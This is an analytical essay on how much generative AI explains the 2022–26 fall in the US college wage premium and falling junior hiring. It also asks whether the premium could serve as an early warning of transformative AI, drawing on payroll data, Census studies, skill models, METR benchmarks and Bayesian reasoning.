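The estimate of AI's share of the fall in the college wage premium combines this kind of comparison with the kinds of jobs that graduates do. It comes from the three economists' other paper, *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*. According to The College Investor, the average graduate's job scored 0.473 for exposure in 2022 and the average non-graduate's job 0.302. The abstract on Marginal Revolution puts the effect of full exposure on log pay at −0.086 by 2026. The calculation has three steps:

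exposure gap = 0.473 − 0.302 = 0.171

effect on the premium = 0.171 × (−0.086) = −0.0147

share of the fall = −0.0147 / −0.051 = 0.29

AI exposure would therefore explain about 1.5 of the 5.1 log points, or 29 percent. The three economists report roughly 28 percent, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The College Investor gives their full range as 28 to 32 percent.

The calculation assumes that each extra point of exposure lowers pay by the same amount, for graduates and non-graduates alike, so the result is proportional to the pay estimate. The table keeps the exposure gap at 0.171 and replaces the pay estimate of −0.086 with the estimates from the employer survey for 2023–2025. Those estimates cover only sectors with a lot of office work, so the table shows how sensitive the share is to the pay estimate but does not give better values for the share.

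| Estimate of β | Source | Effect on premium, log points | Share of the 5.1-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.086 | Household survey, 2026 | −1.5 | 29 percent |
| −0.116 | Employer survey, alternative weights | −2.0 | 39 percent |
| −0.078 | Employer survey, main weights | −1.3 | 26 percent |
| −0.041 | Employer survey, broader occupation groups | −0.7 | 14 percent |
| −0.021 | Employer survey, no exposure weights | −0.4 | 7 percent |

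The 28 percent is AI's share of the fall in pay, not of the fall in demand. If hours stay the same and σ is 1.6, the formula converts a loss of 1.5 log points in relative pay into a fall in demand of about 2.4 log points. At that value of σ, the total change in demand for graduates since 2022 may be no more than about one log point in either direction, because the number of graduates also grew. In that case, demand would have risen without AI. AI's share of the fall in demand would be more than 100 percent if demand fell, and meaningless if it rose.

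A comparison between jobs also misses any effect of AI that is the same in all of them. If AI made everyone 3 percent more productive and raised all pay by 3 percent, the year constant would absorb the raise. This is a serious problem for measuring AI's effect on living standards, but a smaller one for the graduate premium, because an equal percentage change in all pay leaves the premium unchanged.

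The calculation also leaves out some effects that do change the pay gap. Suppose the average graduate earns $40 an hour, and 1 percent of graduates take $25 shop jobs because firms no longer hire them as $50 analysts. Average graduate pay falls by 25 cents, or 0.6 percent, even if pay for analysts and shop workers never changes. The calculation also omits any narrowing of the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates in the same job, which Levy Yeyati and co-authors find. AI's share could therefore be larger than 28 percent. It could also be smaller if the pay estimate includes the effects of the slump in technology or of other changes that hit office work.

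Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín call the pattern noncausal. Even if AI caused all of the part linked to exposure, about 3.6 of the 5.1 log points would remain unexplained. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution, wrote "I do not see AI as driving these changes" but gave no reasons there.

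## Would early replacement by AI show up in pay or in hiring first?

A firm that needs less graduate labour can pay its graduates less or employ fewer of them. The college wage premium responds directly only when firms change pay. If they start by hiring fewer juniors, AI could take over graduate work for a year or more while the premium stays flat or rises.

### Why firms would cut hiring first

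Employers can stop advertising vacancies in a day, but they seldom cut anyone's pay. Many review salaries once a year, and a union contract can fix them for longer. Even the pay offered to new recruits rarely falls, according to 2025 research by Jonathon Hazell and Bledi Taska. An employer can still lower a job's relative pay by freezing it while other wages rise, but this is slow. If other wages grow by 3 percent a year, a freeze takes about twenty months to lower relative pay by 5 percent.

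Firms can also shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors, 15 percent of them leave or are promoted each year, and the firm decides it needs only 80. If it stops hiring, it has 85 juniors after one year and 72 after two, so it reaches 80 in about sixteen months. Dismissing 20 people would be quicker, but the firm might owe severance pay, and it would have to recruit again if AI proved less capable than it had hoped.

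*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) models firms that expect AI to automate junior work and find it costly to change the size of their staff, so they reduce hiring now. Hiring can therefore fall before AI does any of the work. This would explain why junior employment started to drop within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger could not test the role of expectations directly. If firms have overestimated AI, they may later reverse some of the fall.

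### When the average moves the wrong way

A fall in junior hiring can raise graduates' average pay. Suppose an economy has 20 junior graduates who earn $25 an hour and 80 senior ones who earn $50, so the average is $45. The table shows three ways demand for the juniors might weaken.

| | Graduates' pay | Average | Change, log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 at $25, 80 at $50 | $45.00 | |
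| Half the juniors have no job | 10 at $25, 80 at $50 | $47.22 | +4.8 |
| Half the juniors take shop jobs at $20 | 10 at $20, 10 at $25, 80 at $50 | $44.50 | −1.1 |
| All juniors keep their jobs on 10 percent less pay | 20 at $22.50, 80 at $50 | $44.50 | −1.1 |

If half the juniors are out of work and non-graduates' pay stays the same, the graduate premium rises by 4.8 log points just as replacement begins. If those juniors work in shops instead, the premium falls slightly, by the same amount as if every junior had taken a 10 percent pay cut.

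With the fixed-weight age adjustment that Katz and Murphy used, the premium would not change, because neither juniors nor seniors earn less. The loss of juniors could still show up in the decomposition through hours of work. A junior on half a senior's pay counts as half as much labour, so graduate labour falls from 90 units to 85, a drop of 5.7 log points. With the adjusted premium, the formula gives a demand shift of −5.7. With the raw average and σ at 1.6, it gives 1.6 × 4.8 − 5.7, or about +2, so demand for graduates would appear to have risen.

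American industries show a similar pattern. Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, compared sectors from late 2022 onwards. Employment in computer systems design fell by 5 percent, while average weekly pay there rose by 16.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. In the 10 percent of sectors most exposed to AI, employment fell by 1 percent and pay rose by 8.5 percent.

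The loss of juniors probably explains only part of the sector's 9-point lead over the national average in pay growth. If all the jobs lost in computer systems design had been junior ones, with the pay and proportions in the example, average pay would have risen by 2.3 percent, about a quarter of that lead. Firms may have replaced more juniors with seniors than the change in total employment suggests, or the people who stayed may have received larger raises.

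### What payroll records show

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It divides occupations into five groups by Eloundou's AI exposure score.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

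There was no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 percent. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups at the start. A 19 percent shortfall among the young workers in those two groups is therefore about 1 percent of all employment in the sample, which would barely show in a statistic for the whole workforce.

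Firms made the change by hiring less. The rate at which people leave their jobs has fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages, and among young workers it has fallen at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If firms had been dismissing young staff because of AI, the rate should have risen in the exposed jobs.

Base pay changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew a little more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, for both older and young workers. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious link with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed jobs.

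Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at whether people in each occupation use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them or to work on tasks with it. Where use leaned one standard deviation further towards handing tasks over, employment of the occupation's youngest workers fell by about 10 percentage points relative to other occupations. The effect was smaller for older workers. Working on tasks with AI was not linked to falling employment. This is the best evidence in the payroll data that AI is involved, because interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce the same pattern.

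### Education and other doubts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main result halves when they control for education. Without controls, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of each occupation's workers who have degrees shrinks the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. In a second sample, which includes firms that ADP has covered only since 2021, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

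This has two possible explanations. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates in general, and exposed jobs would then have done badly because they employ many graduates. Alternatively, AI may replace the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up at most 35 percent of workers in every occupation in the least exposed fifth. However, even among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, the exposed ones fell behind, so a problem specific to graduates cannot be the whole explanation.

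Exposed jobs were also on a different path before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, returning the gap to its 2018–19 level by November 2022. The other 17 points came later and are hard to explain as a return to normal.

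The firms in the sample may not be typical either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers widened by about 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large national household survey. The two sources are close in professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They differ most in education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore warn against applying the 19 percent to the whole economy, and describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's causal effect.

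Official employment records support the direction of their result. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) used Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, measured state by state, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Their employment dropped by 12 percent over ten quarters, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Their earnings growth slowed only slightly.

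Tucker also finds that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this is partly because the rate is calculated from a smaller number of young workers. A firm with 100 young workers that hires 20 a year has a hiring rate of 20 percent. With only 88 young workers, it could keep the same rate while hiring fewer than 18. Tucker estimates that interest-rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment, but finds no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hiring.

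### Following graduates by what they studied

An occupational pay series misses graduates who never enter the occupation. A computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop is counted as a shop worker, and pay for programmers does not change. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, classify people by degree subject, which avoids this problem. They scored each subject by the jobs its recent graduates used to enter and by how much of that work AI could do. They then linked degree records to earnings records and compared successive classes of graduates.

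According to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption*, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, reports that these graduates are the most exposed tenth and that their earnings loss is about as large as economists would expect from graduating into a severe recession. About half of the loss came from lower earnings within the industries that hired them, and the other half from graduates moving into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail.

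Hill's *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (2026) reports that the earnings of the most exposed group had already weakened before ChatGPT, and that its design cannot determine how much of the later fall is due to AI. The gaps narrow as graduates switch to better jobs, but they do not close within the period covered. McClure's *Graduation Disruption* (2026) reports that graduates in computing subjects still have higher starting pay than most others.

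Losses of this size among new graduates hardly affect the overall premium. Suppose the most exposed subjects account for a tenth of each year's graduates, and people who have graduated since 2022 make up a tenth of all graduate workers. A 13 percent loss in those subjects then lowers average graduate pay by 0.1 × 0.1 × 13, or 0.13 percent. Even if every recent graduate had lost 13 percent, the average would have fallen by only 1.3 percent. So although the premium is falling at the same time as junior hiring, most of its 5.1 log point fall must have come from graduates who were already working, or from faster pay growth for non-graduates.

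Other evidence casts some doubt on the idea that graduates are leaving their fields. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds that the share of young graduates entering the three most common occupations for their degree has changed little, even among those with the most exposed degrees. This may differ from the Census finding partly because the Census team measures work in the first quarter after graduation, when the effect is largest, and some of those graduates later find jobs closer to their degree.

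### Firms that have adopted AI

Comparing occupations or degree subjects does not show whether the firms that cut junior hiring use AI. To check this, Hosseini and Lichtinger used online profiles and job advertisements from Revelio Labs, covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These made up 3.7 percent of the firms but about 16 percent of the jobs in the data.

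Junior employment at AI adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters by about 9 percent relative to other firms after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. To rule out firm-wide shocks, Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, and again found a decline of roughly 9 percent. Slower hiring accounts for most of the decline. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the adopters' advertisements for junior jobs.

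This design is closer to the mechanism than a comparison of occupations, but the firms chose when to adopt AI. A company that had already decided to run with fewer juniors might advertise for AI specialists as part of the same plan. Many firms use AI without ever placing such an advertisement and so count as non-adopters, which probably makes the estimated effect too small. Hosseini and Lichtinger caution that their result does not carry over directly to the whole economy. Total junior employment need not fall if the juniors whom adopters turn away find similar jobs at other firms.

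### Surveys that find no special problem for graduates

If AI were already keeping large numbers of graduates out of work, unemployment among new graduates should have risen faster than among other groups. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this using Current Population Survey data from June to August 2026. They argue that 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces use AI for an effect to show.

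They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who say they want a job but are not officially counted as unemployed made the unemployment rate nearly 2 percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Across occupations, they found some sign that unemployment had risen more in jobs that people can do remotely.

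The Census result for degree subjects could be correct even though Fairlie and Wu's data don't show it. A 5-point fall in the employment rate for a tenth of graduates lowers the rate for all graduates by only 0.5 points, which is hard to detect in a household survey. Graduates who take restaurant jobs also count as employed. But Fairlie and Wu studied a later period, when the ADP shortfall was larger, so their result is evidence against a general collapse in graduate hiring.

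The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) also argues against an AI explanation. Young graduates' jobs score 1.00 on its AI exposure index, compared with −0.61 for the jobs of young people without degrees. If AI were driving the weak job market, unemployment should have risen more among graduates, but it rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. The institute also reports that 85 percent of young graduates work in broad occupational groups that have grown since 2023.

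The argument about occupations is weaker than the comparison with non-graduates, because total employment can grow while firms replace juniors with experienced staff. But the comparison assumes that graduates and non-graduates do not compete for jobs. If graduates who cannot find office work take shop jobs, unemployment may rise among non-graduates even though AI has affected only graduate jobs. The Census finding that graduates moved into retail makes this plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

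A general hiring slowdown and a smaller effect of AI can also occur together. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of the deterioration in young workers' outcomes between April 2023 and December 2025 to fewer job openings overall. It attributes a meaningful share, particularly among new graduates, to demand for AI-related jobs.

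### Why pay is stable in some data and falling in others

Base pay for young workers has held up in the ADP records, but Azar and colleagues find lower pay in jobs exposed to AI. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

Base pay excludes bonuses, so the ADP data could miss a fall in total pay, particularly in finance and technology. For example, an analyst with a salary of $80,000 and a bonus of $20,000 loses 10 percent of total pay if the bonus halves, but base pay does not change. The findings on starting pay are harder to reconcile, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined new hires. They used salaries that firms paid, whereas Azar and colleagues used advertised pay and Revelio's estimates.

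Firms that hire fewer people may also pick better ones, so average starting pay can rise even as they cut their offers. Suppose a firm used to hire ten juniors at an average of $60,000, and the stronger five averaged $65,000. If it now hires only people like those five and offers each of them 5 percent less than before, average starting pay in its payroll data rises to $61,750.

Whether a pay loss shows up depends on whom workers are compared with. Suppose a software company raises its analysts' pay by 5 percent and everyone else's by 10 percent, while a hotel raises all pay by 5 percent. The analysts' raise matches that of the hotel staff but is 5 points smaller than their own colleagues'. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare pay across all firms in their sample, whereas the largest falls that Azar and colleagues report come from comparisons within the same firm. ADP's data on occupations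 would also leave out the half of the Census earnings loss that came from graduates moving to other industries.

If exposed workers now change employers less often, as Azar and colleagues find, firms have more power over pay and can let it fall behind while employment holds steady. In the ADP data, base pay grew more slowly for exposed workers of all ages who stayed with their employers. This fits the explanation, though the difference was small.

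David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. Suppose a junior lawyer checks citations and drafts contracts. If AI does the checking, the remaining work needs more expertise, so a firm may employ fewer juniors without paying them less. If AI does the drafting, many more people could do the remaining work, and pay should fall. Both can happen at once, and their effects on average pay can cancel out.

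Davis's results for 205 occupations support the idea that AI can raise or lower pay. Exposure to AI has no overall link with pay growth since late 2022. But one standard deviation more exposure goes with pay growth 0.28 percentage points slower in occupations where experienced workers earn no more than beginners, and about 0.2 points faster in those where experience raises pay most.

If junior pay had stayed stable only because employers are slow to adjust it, it should have begun to fall by now. The ADP data end more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, by which time most employers had reviewed salaries several times. Slow adjustment was a good explanation in 2023, but in 2026 stronger selection of new hires and changes in the work itself are more likely reasons.

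## Could the graduate pay gap give early warning of transformative AI?

A falling college wage premium can warn of transformative AI only if transformative AI would lower the premium. Two recent models of AI and skills predict a fall. But the prediction depends on which work AI takes over, and both models describe changes much smaller than an industrial revolution.

### Which way the premium would move

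In a numerical example by Bloom and colleagues, AI lowers the pay premium for high-skill workers because it substitutes for them more easily than low-skill workers do. A stock of AI worth half the stock of industrial robots lowers high-skill pay by about 10 percent and raises low-skill pay by about 6 percent. Low-skill workers gain because AI makes skilled work plentiful and their own work relatively scarce.

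In the example, the elasticity between the two kinds of work is 1.5. This elasticity plays the same role as σ in the canonical model, and credible estimates of σ range from about 1.4 to 4 or more. With an elasticity of 4, the same stock of AI would raise the premium by about 28 percent instead of lowering it by 15 percent.

A high σ makes the measured fall in demand for graduates since 2022 large, but it also makes that fall harder to attribute to AI. In this model, AI can lower the premium only if its elasticity of substitution with graduates is above σ.

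Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, predict lower inequality for a different reason. In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each task requires certain levels of five skills. Using the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979, they estimate that workers who fall one step short of a requirement, on a seven-step scale, are 4.3 percent less productive at that task. AI can speed up a task for everyone, take it over completely or simplify it by lowering the skill it requires. They used language models to judge how far AI would speed up, take over or simplify each of 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

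With moderate progress, average pay rises by 28 percent in the long run. The 90–10 ratio, which compares pay near the top with pay near the bottom, falls by 13 percent with slow progress, 24 percent with moderate progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. Simplification causes the whole fall by letting less skilled workers compete for jobs they could not do before. Without it, inequality would rise slightly. Pay at the very top hardly changes.

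The college wage premium, a different measure from the 90–10 ratio, would probably fall too. Verbal skills lose the most value in the model, and degrees in law, political science and philosophy lose value relative to engineering. The decomposition would record this as a fall in demand for graduates.

Pay inequality could fall a long way without transformative AI, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to how much AI has changed the economy. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent in the moderate case, but average pay rises by only 0.3 percent. Even the 28 percent gain is close to what economists expect from moderate AI progress, which is annual growth of 2.9 percent instead of 2.4 percent.

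### AI that replaces everyone alike

The premium gives no warning of AI that replaces graduates and other workers to the same extent. In the canonical model, the premium depends only on relative supply S/U, the demand index D and σ. Suppose machines take over 40 percent of each group's work. Graduates' share of the work falls from α to 0.6α, and other workers' share from 1 − α to 0.6(1 − α). The ratio between the two is still α/(1 − α), so D doesn't change. If employers also cut both groups' hours by 40 percent, S/U doesn't change either, and the premium stays the same whatever the value of σ.

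Pay could halve for both graduates and other workers without changing the graduate pay premium. If graduates' pay drops from $40 an hour to $20 and other workers' pay from $25 to $12.50, the log premium stays at 0.470.

Labour's share of income would show the change. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and workers receive $60 of it. If pay halves while output doubles, workers receive $30 out of $200, or 15 percent. If pay rises by half while output quadruples, they receive $90 out of $400, or 22.5 percent. Labour's share falls sharply in both cases, so real pay is needed to show whether workers are poorer or richer.

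| How AI changes work | Premium | Graduates' real pay | Other workers' real pay | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces mainly graduates | Falls if AI replaces them easily enough | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Simplifies skilled tasks | Probably falls | Rises a little | Rises most | Falls if AI also takes over tasks |
| Replaces both groups alike | No change | Rises or falls | Changes by the same percentage | Falls sharply |
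| Makes both groups equally more productive | No change | Rises | Rises | Little change |

AI might also reach graduates first and other workers later. If graduates' pay fell by 20 percent, the premium would drop by 22 log points. If robots then cut other workers' pay by 20 percent, the premium would return to its old level, and someone watching only the premium would think the job market had recovered. The premium can give a warning only between the two shocks, so it would work best if AI took over office work many years before physical work.

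### Past false alarms

Economists have misread a falling graduate premium before. As Fox recounts, Richard Freeman concluded from the fall in the 1970s that too many Americans were getting degrees, a case he summed up in *The Overeducated American* (1976). He was largely right about the cause, but he was wrong to treat the fall as lasting, since the premium then rose for about two decades.

The slowdown in demand for graduates from the 1990s would also have misled a forecaster. It could have looked like machines taking over graduate work, but it began long before generative AI.

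How often the data would have given a false alarm depends on the rule for raising one. The table applies four possible rules to the American record.

| Rule for raising an alarm | 1971–79 | Late 1990s to 2022 | 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium falls by about 5 log points in four years | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demand for graduates grows more slowly than its earlier trend | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand for graduates falls, with σ at 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
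| Demand for graduates falls, with σ at 1.4 to 1.6 | No | No | Unclear |

With σ at 4, Katz and Murphy's figures for the 1970s give a change in demand for graduates of 4 × (−11.5) + 28.9, or about −17 log points. With σ at 1.41, the change is about +13. An economist using the higher value in 1979 would have reported a sharp fall in demand for graduates just before the graduate pay premium began its long rise.

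Every rule that clearly raises an alarm for 2022–26 also raised one before generative AI existed. The one rule that raised no earlier alarm gives no clear answer now, because its result depends on whether the supply of graduates has grown by more or less than about 2 percent a year.

These cases also give a rough false-alarm rate. Of the fifteen or so four-year periods between 1963 and 2022, the rule based on a fall in the premium would have raised an alarm in the two that cover the 1970s (13 percent), and the rule based on a slowdown in demand would have done so in about eight (53 percent). This is a very small sample from one country, but it shows that measuring demand against an old trend makes a poor alarm.

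### Would the warning come in time?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

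The job market has changed far less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job loss in payroll records up to June 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) put employment growth since ChatGPT's release at 1.1 percent a year in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grew 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed.

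The contrast may exist because economic effects lag behind capabilities. Firms have to buy the tools, reorganise work and train people before output rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that the United States is moving from this investment phase into a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, up from an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade, but added that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes a similar pattern in the 1990s, when output per hour rose before broader measures of efficiency clearly did.

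The productivity figures could themselves give a false alarm. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. It also finds that the current data look nothing like those from the internet boom.

Althoff and Reichardt's model gives a rough idea of how long the lag might be. In an earlier version of the paper (Althoff and Reichardt, 2025), they compared predicted changes in each occupation's share of total pay with actual changes since ChatGPT's release, and found that about 8 percent of the predicted long-run effect had appeared by mid-2025. If that is right, most of the effect is still to come, even if AI stopped improving now. But the comparison assumes that AI caused the changes, so it can't show that the rest will follow.

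The other possible reason is that the measured capabilities do not carry over to most work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model by trial and error when software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Such training is harder for tasks like choosing a research direction or advising a client, and many graduates are paid for that kind of judgement.

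Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. If real work trailed benchmarks by 18 months, steady progress would keep the gap about the same size. Naam finds that it has been growing, which supports the view that some of the capability does not carry over to real work.

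Errors in METR's measurements are unlikely to explain the contrast. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The task lengths were less certain, as a systematic error in those times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

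The two explanations predict different patterns of pay. If effects are only delayed, pay should weaken in any exposed job some years after employers adopt AI. If capabilities carry over only to work that is easy to check, pay should weaken for programmers and bookkeepers but hold up in equally exposed jobs that depend on judgement. Economists could test this by scoring occupations for how easily someone can check the output, then comparing pay in jobs with similar AI exposure but different scores.

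The premium would give a slow warning under either explanation. The gap between the official median wages moved by more than 4 log points in two quarters of 2022. The premium has fallen by about 1.3 log points a year since 2022, and at that pace it takes about three years to move that far. Capabilities that double every 3.6 months would double ten times in those three years. Averaging several quarters would shorten the wait, but not to a few months.

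### How much one signal should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a sharp fall in the graduate pay premium should change a forecaster's belief that AI is replacing graduates widely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forecaster starts by thinking there is a 20 percent chance of this. The fall would appear 60 percent of the time if AI is replacing graduates widely, and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. Seeing the fall should then raise the forecaster's estimate to about 43 percent.

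Among 1,000 imagined economies, AI is replacing graduates widely in 200, and the premium falls in 120 of those. It also falls in 160 of the other 800. The premium has therefore fallen in 280 economies, and AI is replacing graduates in 120 of them:

120 / (120 + 160) = 43 percent

A fall in the premium more than doubles the probability that AI is widely replacing graduates, but leaves it below 50 percent. If the premium does not fall, the probability drops to 80 / (80 + 640), or 11 percent.

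The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Using the 13 percent rate from the American record raises the 43 percent to 53 percent. Using the 53 percent rate for the rule based on a slowdown in demand lowers the 43 percent to 22 percent, which makes the signal almost worthless.

A second signal helps to the extent that its causes differ from those of the first. Suppose junior hiring in exposed jobs falls in 70 percent of the economies where AI is replacing graduates and in 30 percent of the others. If the two signals were independent within each group, both would appear in 84 of the 200 economies where AI is replacing graduates and in 48 of the other 800. Seeing both would raise the probability that AI is replacing graduates from 43 to 64 percent.

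But a slump in office work can lower both the premium and junior hiring without any help from AI. Suppose that, where the premium has already fallen, junior hiring also falls 80 percent of the time if AI is replacing graduates and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. Both signals then appear in 96 economies of each kind:

96 / (96 + 96) = 50 percent

The second signal now adds 7 percentage points instead of 21. If junior hiring holds up despite the fall in the premium, the probability drops to 24 / (24 + 64), or 27 percent. A forecaster who treats several effects of the same office slump as independent evidence will become far too confident.

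Widespread replacement of graduates is also not the same as transformative AI, which might replace all workers alike. Suppose the forecaster gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance and thinks it would affect graduates first in half of the possible cases. In those cases, the premium would fall 60 percent of the time. In the other half, it would fall only for unrelated reasons, 20 percent of the time. The premium would then fall in 40 percent of all transformative cases, and seeing it fall would raise the forecaster's probability of transformative AI from 20 to only 33 percent.

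### Other indicators

No single indicator is fast, broad and free of false alarms. The table compares the premium with four others that forecasters could watch.

| Indicator | Speed | Coverage | Likely causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| College wage premium | Monthly data, but slow to stand out from noise | All employees, but misses changes common to both groups | A surge of graduates, rising pay in low-wage jobs |
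| Junior hiring in payroll records | About two months | Client firms of one payroll company | The end of a hiring boom, higher interest rates |
| Starting pay of new graduates | Fast in job advertisements, slow in official records | A small share of workers | A weak year to graduate |
| Labour's share of income | Quarterly, with revisions | Whole economy | Long trends that began before AI |
| Real wages of both groups | Monthly | Everyone in paid work | Inflation, job losses that change who is counted |

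**Junior hiring.** Payroll records are the fastest source of data on hiring. The Stanford lab's Canaries Dashboard, part of its AI Economic Indicators, updates its employment series every month. The June 2026 release covered 25,000 firms with 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations, but these firms are not representative of the economy.

Hiring figures can also mislead after a boom. Fox notes that the number of employees rose by 53 percent at Microsoft and 93 percent at Amazon between 2019 and 2022, so weak hiring afterwards may partly be a correction for overhiring. Household surveys of young people are noisy too. Unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.1 percent in September 2025 to 7.1 percent in January 2026, so a forecaster who raised an alarm in September would have had doubts by January.

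New graduates' pay can react before average pay does, but official data on it arrive slowly. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* appeared in September 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release. Data on advertised pay are available much sooner, but they show only what employers offer.

**Labour's share and real wages** cover the case that the graduate pay premium misses, where AI replaces graduates and non-graduates alike. Althoff and Reichardt's formula illustrates how far labour's share could move. If AI takes over 22 percent of an occupation's tasks, the average in their moderate scenario, and does them 27 percent more cheaply, workers receive about 80 percent of the occupation's revenue instead of all of it. The model leaves out other kinds of capital, so the actual share would start below 100 percent.

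The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker follows the share of income that goes to capital rather than labour. According to the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the tracker covers 12 measures of explosive growth driven by AI, including productivity, interest rates, spending on computing and electricity generation. None of them measures pay by education.

For each measure, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. It then ranks the latest figures against the simulations. A figure at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. In July 2026, six measures were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two strong evidence. The measures of output and productivity growth were neutral, and the lab found no decisive evidence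 of transformation.

If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 measures should reach the 80th percentile by chance, and 0.6 should reach the 95th. Six reached the 80th and two reached the 95th. But the measures tend to move together, and the test counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. For example, the capital share is rated as strong evidence even though the lab describes its rise as the continuation of a historical trend. That rating is consistent with transformative AI, but it would have been the same if the old trend had continued without AI.

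Most of the tracker's measures would confirm a transformation only after it had begun. Real interest rates could move earlier, because people who expect to be much richer want a higher return for saving now. The lab counts them as mild evidence, since they are high but within their historical range. Heavy government borrowing would also raise them, so they too can give false alarms.
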